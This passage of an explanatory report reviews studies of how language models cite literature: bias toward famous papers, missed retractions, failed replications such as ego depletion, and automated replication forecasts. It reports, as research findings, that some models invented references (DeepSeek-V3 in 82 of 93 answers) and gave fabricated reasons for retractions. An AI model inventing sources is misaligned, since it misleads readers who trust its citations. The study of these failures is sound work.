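Liu and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by looking only at cited papers from before 2024. The age gap was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting sentences than for others, so the cutoff doesn't explain why the gap is largest there. But for these papers they report only this difference, not how much older the models' choices were overall, so the general preference for older papers could be considerably smaller than the headline figures suggest.

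A model that favours famous papers can also favour older ones, because new papers have had little time to collect citations. This may be why GPT-4o cited too few of the most recent papers even when its training data covered them.

Averages can also hide gaps in coverage. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Poe and Dryer, 2026) reports a "missing middle" in literature reviews written by AI. The reviews cited a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' paywalls. Such a review could have an ordinary median publication year despite the gap of roughly three decades.

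However, evidence from actual use suggests that language models lead people to slightly newer and less-cited papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of abstracts to identify researchers who had started writing with language models, and compared their preprints up to June 2024 with those of other researchers. The adopters began to cite papers that were about 0.38 years newer, with 2.3% lower citation impact. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached the preprint server arXiv through Bing also opened slightly newer and less-cited papers than those who came through Google.

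These effects are small, and the design can't show that the models caused them. Many adopters may have used a chatbot only to polish their English. Newer papers also tend to have fewer citations, so the two changes may be the same change. Still, the results show that a bias in what models recall doesn't necessarily carry over to what people cite. Researchers can reject suggestions, and a search engine can find papers that a model wouldn't produce from memory. Some search systems favor recently dated pages, which would offset a preference for old papers. Most experiments on fame excluded search, so their results apply mainly to answers given without it.

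### What does a preference for famous papers cost?

Citing a famous older paper does readers fairly little harm if its findings are sound. A summary that cites Doll and Hill's 1950 paper on smoking and lung cancer gives the reader a true conclusion, though without the better estimates that came later. The harm is mainly to other researchers. Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, point out that citing a famous work in place of the original source credits the idea to the wrong person, and that this most harms researchers from underrepresented groups.

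Favoring famous papers also makes a literature search slightly worse. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) describes a system that tries to find the papers that review articles cite. The researchers added a reranker, which reorders search results, to favor highly cited papers. This generally made the results match the reviews' references less well, as did favoring recent papers. Review authors apparently don't usually pick the more famous of two similar papers.

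Human reference lists are, however, an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged only 51% of the papers in authors' reference lists to be at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of those in the best automated rankings. Part of the gap comes from foundational papers and software, which authors cite for good reasons although they are off topic. Even so, a model that departs from an author's list hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

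When a classic paper is unsound, a bias towards famous papers does more harm if the correction is little known. The 2015 peanut trial soon became one of the best-known studies in its field, so a model with this bias should find it easily. Most failed replications get much less attention than the original finding, so the model would tend to leave them out. This is probably a bigger risk in psychology than with large modern drug trials, where highly cited findings are more reliable.

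Authors who disagree with earlier work tend to cite recent and relatively obscure papers. Models most often replaced these citations with older ones, and they often dropped the critical sentence as well. A model that does this may well leave out both the failed replication and any hint of doubt when asked about ego depletion.

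## Do language models notice that a paper has been retracted?

In experiments since 2024, language models have warned about anywhere from none to roughly half of the retracted papers they were tested on. Much of that variation seems to come from what the researchers asked the model to do and whether it could look anything up. A retraction should be the easiest change in a finding's standing for a model to catch, since the journal usually adds the word "retracted" to the paper's title.

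### Asked to rate a paper or check its claims

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) report a September 2024 test in which ChatGPT 4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or questionable articles and never mentioned a retraction or concern. They chose the articles that had drawn the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model would have had the most chances to learn what was wrong with those. The knowledge cutoff explains very little of the result, since only eight of the articles first attracted serious concerns after the model's training data ended in October 2023.

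The team began with a mixed sample of 219 articles. Journals had retracted or withdrawn 153 of them outright, retracted and republished 26, and only corrected 12. Another 11 had drawn criticism only in places like PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on papers. A report on one of those 11 could reasonably leave the criticism out, but that reasoning doesn't apply to the 153 that were retracted or withdrawn outright.

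The team dropped two of the 219 articles because it had accidentally given ChatGPT their retraction notices instead of their abstracts. ChatGPT's grades for these two averaged 1.01 and 1.13 on a scale where 4 is the best, while 73% of the other articles averaged between 3 and 4. So the model apparently marks a paper down when the notice is part of the text, although it might have given a low grade to any text that contained no research.

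The model could also have scored some papers lower because they were retracted, without mentioning the retractions. Twenty-seven articles had average scores below 2.5, clearly lower than the rest. But the model's stated reasons were mostly that the study was weak or unoriginal, and the closest it came to identifying the real problem was calling the topics of five articles controversial.

In a follow-up, the team took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT 4o-mini ten times whether each was true. They left out articles that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations. The model rated the claim true in 44% of the 610 answers, partly true or consistent with research in another 22%, unproven or unsupported in about 22%, and false in only 1%. For five of the claims, three of them about Covid-19, all ten answers were doubtful or negative. The Covid-19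 results may reflect special safeguards, or just the amount of text written about the pandemic.

The 66% rate of favorable answers doesn't show how often the retracted papers misled ChatGPT, because a claim from a retracted paper can still be true and the team didn't ask about similar claims from sound papers. But ChatGPT endorsed at least one false claim, that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

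### Asked whether a paper has been retracted

ChatGPT may have been able to identify some of these retractions but left them out because nobody asked. In a 2026 test, Thelwall asked three open models about retractions without giving them search, and their answers suggest that the knowledge is mostly missing or can't be retrieved. The best of the three, GPT OSS 120B, identified only 18% of 161 high-profile retracted articles as retracted, although journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

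The three models tended to recognize the same articles. All three recognized 14, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, and all three missed 125. The 14 are presumably the retractions that people wrote about most. For many of the others, the models' training data may not have included the retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found about 12,200 retracted papers in one public training dataset, and for 79% of them the dataset contained no mention of the retraction.

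Models often gave a wrong explanation even when their verdict was correct. Gemma 3 correctly identified a *Nature* paper on superconductivity near room temperature as retracted, but gave fabricated data as the reason. According to the retraction notice, the paper misreported where its materials came from and how the team made and processed its measurements. For many of the wrong verdicts, the explanation was that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which was true but a poor reason to answer "no" instead of "I can't tell".

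When a paper's text included a retraction label, the models nearly always used it. Thelwall also gave them about 34,000 articles from eight journals to check for false alarms, and three of these turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

False alarms were rare. The three models raised 28 in total from titles and abstracts, which Thelwall doesn't break down by model. Full texts led to 55, with 40 from GPT OSS and 15 from Gemma 3.

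Retractions are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that one paper in 500 has been retracted. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that carry out research, predicts roughly this share among the citations of a system that draws broadly on the literature. Of 500,000 papers, 1,000 would be retracted, and a model with GPT OSS's 18% detection rate would flag 180 of them. If it also flagged 28 in every 34,070 of the remaining 499,000, it would add about 410 false alarms. Only 180 of its 590 flags, or about 30%, would be correct.

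This assumes that all 28 false alarms came from GPT OSS, which is the worst case. The answer also depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Retracted papers detected | False alarms | Papers that are retracted | "Retracted" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 28 in 34,070 | 1 in 500 | 30% |
| 18% | 14 in 34,070 | 1 in 500 | 47% |
| 5% | 28 in 34,070 | 1 in 500 | 11% |
| 18% | 28 in 34,070 | 1 in 10 | 96% |

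The third row may be closer to ordinary use than the first, because Thelwall chose famous retractions and models probably recognize fewer obscure ones. The last row applies to someone who already has good reason to suspect a paper, perhaps because its author has other retractions. A "retracted" verdict is strong evidence for that person, but for someone checking a normal reading list, it is a reason to look the paper up before discarding it.

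A user learns almost nothing from a "not retracted" verdict. In the first row, it lowers the chance that a paper is retracted from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 610.

### Asked to sort a list of references

Models wrongly flag many more papers when asked to pick out the retracted ones from a list. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions in Retraction Watch's ranking. Another 50 were papers of his that remain in good standing, and the other 32 were by different people named J. Boldt.

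On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of those by his namesakes. The difference suggests that the chatbots relied partly on the author's reputation, although the namesakes' papers may also have been on subjects with fewer retractions.

Both rates are far above the one in Thelwall's test, where fewer than one article in 1,000 was wrongly flagged as retracted. Asking which papers on a list are retracted implies that some of them are, and a name that models associate with retraction appeared throughout this list. Most reference lists contain no such name, so the 4.5% rate is more relevant to them. At that rate, someone who checked 500 ordinary references, one of them retracted, could expect about 22 false alarms and would have at best an even chance of catching the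 retracted one.

Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots three months later, using both the original prompt and a shorter one. This time the chatbots often hedged, calling a paper "worth double-checking" or "likely one of the retracted ones". Metze considers such answers useless in practice, which seems too harsh, since users should double-check any flagged paper anyway. The hedges would be useful if most of them were about papers that really had been retracted, but Retraction Watch's account doesn't show whether they were.

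Serge Horbach, who studies the sociology of science at Radboud University, took the study as a warning not to use language models this way. Thelwall replied, in effect, that people will do so anyway. A conscientious author might paste a reference list into a chatbot to avoid checking every entry by hand.

### Asked the way a researcher would ask

Most people who ask a chatbot about research ask what is known about a topic and never mention retraction. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, came closest to testing how chatbots handle such questions. Between June and September 2025, they asked the free versions of nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. Six of the tools were general chatbots, and three (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) were made for researchers. Ten of the articles were the most cited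 retracted papers on Retraction Watch's list, and the other five had been retracted very recently.

The first question asked for an overview of publications on the article's keywords, and the second asked for relevant articles on the topic. The third asked for a summary of the article, the fourth asked whether it had been retracted, and the fifth asked why. A tool got full marks for an article only if it answered all five correctly, which meant never mentioning the article without a warning.

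| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 articles) | Article appeared in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The first column is a strict measure. An article fails if even one of its five answers is wrong, and Labenbacher and colleagues also marked phrases like "heavily criticized" as wrong because they don't state that the journal retracted the paper. Such a phrase would still have warned a reader to be cautious. The zeros for the research tools therefore don't mean that these tools never recognized a retraction.

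With only 15 articles, chance could also account for most of the differences between the general chatbots. ChatGPT 5's score of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research tools is harder to attribute to chance, since the chatbots together handled 36 of 90 cases correctly and the research tools none of 45. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools rely on their own databases, which may not pick up new retractions promptly. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a small check by the cancer center's librarians in which SciSpace returned a retracted article with no flag, although both the publisher's site and PubMed label the article clearly.

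The second column matters more for anyone who wants a summary of a field, because here the user gave the tool no hint that anything might be wrong. The tools presented between 13% and 53% of the retracted articles as ordinary literature. Claude did second best on the full set of questions but was among the worse tools on topic overviews, so a tool that can answer a question about retraction may not mention one unless asked.

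These rates could overstate or understate the problem. A tool can avoid the error by not finding the paper, and the researchers couldn't distinguish this from leaving the paper out because it was retracted. They later added a comparison with sound articles, which the tools found in up to 90% of cases, but the tools had changed by then. A famous retracted paper is also more likely to turn up in an overview than an obscure one, so the rate for typical retractions may well be lower.

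One of the 15 articles is a 2013 trial of a Mediterranean diet for preventing heart disease. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of problems with how some participants were assigned to diets, and published a corrected analysis with similar results. Citing the 2013 version in an overview is an error, but it leaves the reader with roughly the right idea. Treating Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, also on the list, as valid would be a much more serious error.

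The tools were also inconsistent. Labenbacher and colleagues asked every question twice, and the second answer got a different mark from the first in 2 of 75 cases for ChatGPT 4, the most consistent tool, and 19 of 75 for Consensus, the least. A single good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence about a tool.

### How often a model warns when it does use the paper

A fairer measure would be how often a model included a warning when it used the retracted paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) provide the numbers for this in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They turned the conclusion of each of 93 retracted stem cell papers into a question of the form "Which study concludes that...?" and put the questions to ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3.

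ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on a retracted paper. In 46 of those 74 (62%), it pointed out the retraction, explained the reason and advised caution. Grok 3 used a retracted paper in 69 answers and gave a warning in 32 of them (46%). The study that reports these counts elsewhere gives 47 warnings for ChatGPT and 53 uses for Grok, but its figures on the overlap between the models fit 69.

DeepSeek-V3 used only one retracted paper, without a warning, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers and in all 20 of its answers to comparison questions about sound papers. A test that counted only retracted citations would still rank it first by a wide margin. None of the models called any of the 20 sound papers retracted.

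ChatGPT's 62% is much higher than the rate among scientists. In Hsiao and Schneider's study, only about 5% of the sentences that cited a retracted biomedical paper mentioned the retraction. But ChatGPT had an easier task, because each stem-cell question pointed to a single paper. It sometimes supplied links, so it was probably searching the web at least part of the time. The stem-cell team had found the papers by searching PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a model that looked them up would often have retrieved the label. With a broad question about stem cells, a model might draw on the same papers through reviews that cite them without mentioning the retractions.

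Later papers describe these results in potentially confusing ways. *Dead Science Walking* reports that the three chatbots "used 84 of 93" retracted articles, but this figure counts every article used by at least one of the three, and it leaves out the warnings. Labenbacher and colleagues write that an earlier study by Gu's group found ChatGPT using retracted cancer studies without acknowledgment in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the five cases in 21 given in the press report.

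### Famous and quiet retractions

Nearly all of these tests use well-known retractions, or papers whose titles say they were retracted. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares how several academic search tools handled one well-known retraction and one little-known one. The first was a 2020 paper in *Nature Communications* about mentorship in science, which had drawn heavy public criticism. The second was a 2020 paper that its authors and journal withdrew in 2021 after a reader noticed errors in the analysis. That paper had attracted one post on Retraction Watch, one comment on PubPeer and no mention in other journal articles.

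AI2 Scholar QA, a free tool that answers questions from research papers, described the criticism and retraction of the famous paper but summarized the lesser-known one with no warning. It seems to have relied on later papers' discussion of the famous one, and nobody had written about the other. Undermind, another research tool, flagged only the lesser-known paper. Its record for that paper had "retracted" in the title, but its record for the famous one didn't. The deep research agents from OpenAI and Google, which search the open web, flagged both.

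Two papers are too few to rank the tools, and several tools barely retrieved the quiet paper. But the test shows that a tool can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with the model, because Undermind's result depended on a single word in a database record.

Tay also uploaded the quiet paper as a PDF and asked for a summary. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM all summarized it without a warning. They did the same with a version stamped "RETRACTED" in bold across every page, unless Tay asked about its status. The models Thelwall tested usually identified a label in the title, but he had asked them directly. A user who uploads a clearly marked paper and asks only for its findings may not be told that it was retracted.

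### Are newer models better?

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests. Labenbacher and colleagues used only free versions from the summer of 2025, and paid versions may have searched more thoroughly. Their results for ChatGPT 4 and ChatGPT 5 come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The newer model did slightly better on the full set of questions and no better on topic overviews, but the test covered only 15 articles, too few to show much about the trend.

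Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the leading models of late 2026. The most recent evidence is from October 2026, when McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT about soy labels and about the immune receptor TIGIT, and it recommended a retracted paper each time. They don't say which version of ChatGPT they used, whether it searched the web, or how many other questions they tried. Two failures can't show how common the problem is now, and McIntosh and Agrawal may have picked these two because they were striking.

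Still, these two questions should have been fairly easy. Both asked for trustworthy research, which is about as close as most people come to asking whether a paper has been retracted. Brian Wansink, who co-wrote the soy paper, is one of the best-known names in the retraction records. If ChatGPT had rated papers by their author's reputation, as the chatbots in Metze's test apparently did with Boldt, it would have rated the soy paper as doubtful.

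## Do language models know which findings failed to replicate?

Journals don't usually retract a paper because its finding failed to replicate, so a model usually has no retraction notice to go by. It might still recall the failed replication from its training, predict that a finding no one has tried to replicate won't hold up, or check the claim by analyzing data. It also has to mention the problem to users who ask about the topic but not about replication. Most of the published research is about prediction, and some 2026 papers test whether models can check claims. Few studies test recall directly, and even fewer test whether models raise replication problems unprompted.

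### Ego depletion as a test case

A model's summary of ego depletion depends heavily on which papers it draws on. In the best-known experiment in Baumeister's 1998 paper, hungry students sat in a room that smelled of fresh cookies. Some could eat sweets, while others had to resist them and eat radishes. Everyone then worked on unsolvable puzzles. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the others after about 19. Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that resisting temptation draws on a limited supply of willpower.

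Supportive studies accumulated for more than a decade. In 2010, Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists consider medium to large. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough objected in 2014 that many unsuccessful tests had probably gone unpublished. After they corrected for this, the effect was no longer clearly different from zero.

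Hagger then led a 2016 replication by 23 laboratories, which found an average effect of 0.04. Baumeister objected to the task it used. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs, who had often worked with him, reported that 36 laboratories using two other procedures on about 3,500 people had found an effect of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. That same year, a separate group of 12 laboratories found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10. Baumeister and colleagues still defended the theory in a 2024 review, arguing that longer and more demanding tasks produce the effect.

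| Papers the model draws on | What a faithful summary would say |
|---|---|
| The 1998 paper | Resisting temptation makes people give up much sooner on the next task. |
| The literature up to 2010 | Nearly 200 tests support a medium-to-large effect. |
| The 2016 replication | The effect is close to zero. |
| All three multi-laboratory replications | With the tasks tested, the effect is very small and may be zero. |
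| Baumeister's 2024 review | The effect is real, but researchers need demanding tasks to see it. |
| The whole record | Early estimates were probably far too high. Large replications found little or nothing, and supporters argue that stronger tasks would show more. |

Each summary accurately reflects the papers behind it. The 2010 analysis is perhaps the most likely to mislead a careful model, because a pooled analysis normally deserves more trust than a single experiment, but pooling doesn't help if the failures are left out.

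### Recalling a known failure

The appendix of *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper about making models more truthful, contains one of the few direct tests of recall. It lists a model's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a 2021 collection designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Four of the questions are about psychology findings that failed to replicate. One asks what law of psychology Baumeister's ego-depletion experiments established. The others are similar questions about Amy Cuddy's "power poses", John Bargh's study of people primed with stereotypes of the elderly, and Daryl Bem's claim that people can sense the future.

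LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, got all four wrong. According to its answers, the ego-depletion experiments "establish that humans have a limited amount of willpower" and Bem's study showed that people can predict the future.

The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity in directions associated with true answers. The altered model denied that the ego-depletion and power-pose experiments had established anything, but it still endorsed Bem's findings. Its only answer about Bargh's study was "The law.", which the evaluation counted as true.

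LLaMA-7B's better answers on ego depletion could mean that it had learned about the failed replications but didn't normally use the information, or that the change made it more likely to deny whatever a question assumes. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its 19 psychology questions don't include a similar one about a finding that did replicate.

The test also reveals little about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable and may have seen the TruthfulQA answers in training. A leading model very likely knows by now that ego depletion failed a large replication, since newspapers and textbooks have covered it widely. The same is true of the other three findings. A more informative test would use claims that few people have written about, such as many of those the SCORE project retested, and would include some that replicated and some that didn't.

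### Forecasts by people

Most findings have never been retested, so a model often has no replication result to recall and can only predict one, which people also find difficult. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with results for 28 classic, well-cited experiments in social psychology and decision-making. The forecasts came from a survey and a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the finding's chance of replicating.

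The market predicted that 70% of the findings would replicate and the survey predicted 65%, but only 16 of the 28 (57%) did. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43 and survey answers at 0.26, though with so few findings the survey correlation could be due to chance. The forecasters could tell to some extent which findings would replicate, but they overestimated how many of these classic findings would.

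Experts seem to have done better in SCORE, where they were right about roughly three-quarters of 132 replications (The New York Times, 2026). Guessing would have been right about half the time.

### Forecasts by machines

SCORE also built three automated systems to do the experts' job, and they did much worse. In *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (2026), Rajtmajer and 39 co-authors report that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. They had designed the systems to predict experts' judgments, and the predictions were modestly accurate. Experts are often wrong about replication, so a system that imitates them imperfectly is likely to do worse.

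In *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, the Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit that helped run SCORE, took the result as a reason to be cautious about earlier reports that such methods worked. The same caution would apply to studies that use machine estimates instead of actual replications, such as Wu, Yang and Uzzi's study of psychology papers and their citations.

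A system can also be right more than half the time without being able to tell findings that replicate from those that don't. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) reports on prediction markets run in April 2023 on 30 SCORE claims from six fields, before the outcomes were public. Some traders were computer programs trained on 402 earlier replications. These programs weren't language models; they used 41 features of each paper, including its statistics, authors and journal.

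When the programs traded only with each other, they priced every claim at between 61 and 76 cents on the dollar. In effect, they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. When 97 researchers joined the trading, the prices varied much more but correctly predicted the outcomes of only 16 claims.

In economics, sociology and psychology, researchers also traded without the programs. Going by closing prices, the researchers alone were right about 9 of 15 claims, the programs alone about 8, and the mixed markets about 7.

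Chakravorti and colleagues favor the mixed markets because they judge performance mainly by the average distance between price and outcome. On this measure, the mixed markets beat the programs in four of the six fields, averaging about 0.45 overall against the programs' 0.47. Pricing every claim at 50 cents would have scored 0.50. These differences are small, and with only 30 claims they could easily be due to chance.

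Automated forecasts have since improved. In 2025 the Center for Open Science began a public competition in which teams estimate the probability that each claim in a set will replicate. The competition grades these estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

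None of the 10 teams beat 0.25 in the first round. All 15 teams did in the second, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between the rounds, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a paper on the competition.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reported in August 2026 that only 8 of 15 teams beat the baseline in the final round. The forecasts were still informative, since 61% of the claims that teams rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. But the teams were overconfident about their highest-rated claims.

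Part of the second-round improvement may have been specific to SCORE. All the claims in the first two rounds came from that project, and the teams could train on the first-round outcomes before the second round. The last round used 41 claims from a separate project on health behavior, where fewer findings replicated. The published scores also use each team's best entry, which inflates their results, especially with so few claims.

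The Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it considers automated prediction practical. The results show what automated methods can do, but they don't identify which entries used language models, so they don't show how a chatbot would respond if someone asked it about a paper.

### Models as stand-ins for participants

In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used language models indirectly, as simulated participants in the experiments. One experiment asks participants whether they would travel 20 minutes for a discount. People are more willing to go for a cheap item than for an expensive one, even when the saving is the same. The team collected 1,000 answers per experiment from each model and ran the usual statistical test on them. If the simulated participants showed the original effect,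 the team counted this as a prediction that the finding would replicate with people.

The team used 14 studies that an earlier project had tried to replicate, succeeding with 9. It tested GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Mistral 7B, all since overtaken by newer models. The main result is an F1 score of up to 77%, for Mistral. F1 combines precision (the share of "replicates" predictions that were right) and recall (the share of replicable findings the model identified).

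A forecaster who said "replicates" every time would have done just as well. Its precision on all 14 studies would be 9/14, or 64%, and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 score of

2 × 0.64 × 1 / (0.64 + 1) ≈ 0.78.

Mistral's score covers only 11 of the studies, because the team discarded those for which a model gave too many unusable answers. Seven of these 11 had replicated, so always answering "replicated" again scores 0.78.

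Mistral's predictions were still right for 8 of the 11 studies, compared with 7 for always answering "replicates", and they identified 3 of the 4 findings that had failed. This F1 score is a poor measure because it gives no credit for correctly identifying a failure, which was the purpose of the exercise. If failures are treated as the thing to detect, Mistral's F1 is 0.67, compared with 0.53 for always answering "fails" and zero for always answering "replicates". But one extra correct answer out of 11 is very weak evidence of skill, especially since the team tried 15 combinations of model and settings.

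Saynova and colleagues also emphasize that when the models predicted that a finding would replicate, they were usually right. But some models rarely predicted this. At the least random setting, Mistral's simulated participants supported only 2 of 13 findings. Both had replicated, but so had 7 others that Mistral missed. At this setting a model often gives nearly identical answers every time, which can make it impossible to calculate an effect. The team counted those cases as predicted failures.

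### Predicting published results

Language models look much better on BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues made from 200 neuroscience abstracts. The task is to pick the original abstract over a version with an altered result. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported in *Large language models outperform experts in predicting neuroscience discoveries* that the models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. The researchers counted the version whose wording was more predictable to the model as its choice. They also checked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and concluded that the models had not.

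The correct answer on BrainBench is the published result, whether or not it is true. If the benchmark had included Baumeister's 1998 paper, the correct choice would have been the abstract in which people who had resisted temptation gave up sooner. A forecaster who foresaw that later replications would fail and chose the other abstract would have been marked wrong.

About 90% of the published results in SCORE's sample were significant, but only about half of the retested claims replicated. Someone who always predicted a significant result would therefore forecast published results very well and replications much worse.

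A high BrainBench score is weak evidence that a model can identify findings that will fail to replicate. The test probably measures some knowledge of the brain, because real effects shape what researchers find, and picking the more likely of two plausible results takes some knowledge of the subject. But knowledge of the field's habits and biases also raises scores.

### Checking a claim with data

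A model that can run code can check a finding instead of relying on memory or guesswork. It can reanalyze the original data to see whether the reported result follows from them, or attempt a replication with new data. Reanalysis can catch coding mistakes and fragile statistical choices, but it can't show whether the original sample was a fluke. For example, reanalyzing the 1998 data on radishes and cookies would presumably produce the same gap of about 11 minutes.

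The largest test of reanalysis is *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 4.7 the papers and data for 180 SCORE studies. For each study, the model had to write and run its own analysis of a specified claim five times. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies. Its conclusion matched the original paper's in 80% of these, but its effect estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in only 24%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion about as often, and their effect estimates were that close in 34% and 31% of cases.

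Human analysts had reanalyzed some of the same studies. For the 82 that allow a comparison, Claude agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time and the humans 83% of the time. The higher rate doesn't make Claude the better analyst, because, as Holtdirk and colleagues point out, the humans could choose their own approach, while Claude may have stayed closer to the paper. Claude's estimates correlated at 0.46 with the original effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalysts' estimates. If the original analysis was flawed, a model that follows it closely will repeat the flaw.

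The study also counts agreement with the paper as success throughout, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often Claude judged findings correctly. For some of the 180 studies, the original data were unavailable and Claude received data from a later replication instead. If the finding had failed to replicate, the right answer was to disagree with the paper.

Failure to reproduce a result is ambiguous, because a finding may be true even if nobody can retrace how its data were cleaned. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on human teams that tried to reproduce 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. The teams fully succeeded for 58.2% when they started from the authors' final dataset, but for only 28.4% when they started from the raw data. Much of the difficulty was in reconstructing the data cleaning.

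*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on replicating research claims, using 39 claims that human teams in SCORE had already retested on new data. Twenty of them had replicated. An agent running on GPT-5 reached the same verdict as the human team for 30 claims (77%). The agent matched 26 verdicts with o3, 24 with GPT-4o, and 19 with GPT-5-mini, which is about as many as guessing would match.

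Nguyen and colleagues gave the agents the new data and, in the main test, the human team's analysis code. GPT-5 agreed with the humans less often when it had to write the code itself.

Finding suitable data was much harder. Of the 19 claims with data available online, GPT-5 found at least one of the human team's sources for 12, and every source for only 3. Some of its other suggestions may have been reasonable alternatives, which the grading would have missed. About half of the claims came from experiments, and replicating those requires new participants rather than existing data.

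Newer agents are getting better at replicating research. Hughes (2026) reports in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that Faraday, an agent trained specifically on replication tasks, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it hadn't seen. However, the grades measure the quality of the attempt, not whether the agent reaches the right verdict on a finding.

A chatbot asked to summarize a field would not normally do any of this. Checking even one claim takes data, code and often several attempts, and a summary may rest on dozens of claims. For now, these agents are more useful to someone who doubts a particular finding.

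### Mentioning a failure without being asked

A model might know that ego depletion failed to replicate and still not mention the failure when a student asks how to improve self-control. Little or no published research seems to measure how often this happens.

Models could commonly omit a failed replication from a summary even when they can identify it if asked, since some tools tested by Labenbacher's group recognized retractions when asked but left them out of topic overviews. Most scientists who cite Baumeister's 1998 paper on ego depletion don't mention the failed replication either. But people have written far more about the failure of ego depletion than about most retractions, so a model has had many chances to connect that failure with the paper.

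Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask ordinary questions about a mix of replicated and unreplicated findings, without mentioning replication, and count how often the model specifically warned that a finding had failed to replicate. Then, in a new conversation, they could ask whether each finding had replicated. If the model correctly identified a failure it hadn't warned about earlier, it knew and left it out, whereas if it answered incorrectly, it probably never knew.

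The test needs to include findings that replicated, because otherwise a model could score well by warning about everything. It is true that many findings in psychology don't replicate, but a model could say so about both ego depletion and the Stroop effect, the well-established finding that people are slow to name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. A student who gets the same warning about both doesn't know which to believe.

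## Do language models repeat conclusions that experts have since revised?

Expert bodies usually publish revised conclusions with a date, so researchers can look up both the old answer and the current one. This makes revised conclusions easier to test models on than failed replications. The best models of late 2026 give the current answer most of the time but miss some recent changes. The models tested so far are much worse at saying which answer was accepted in a given earlier year.

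### How the test works

Researchers ask a model a question whose authoritative answer has changed and see which answer it gives. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask about a 45-year-old Korean woman who wants to know whether she is obese. She has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, an 87 cm waist, diabetes and a fatty liver.

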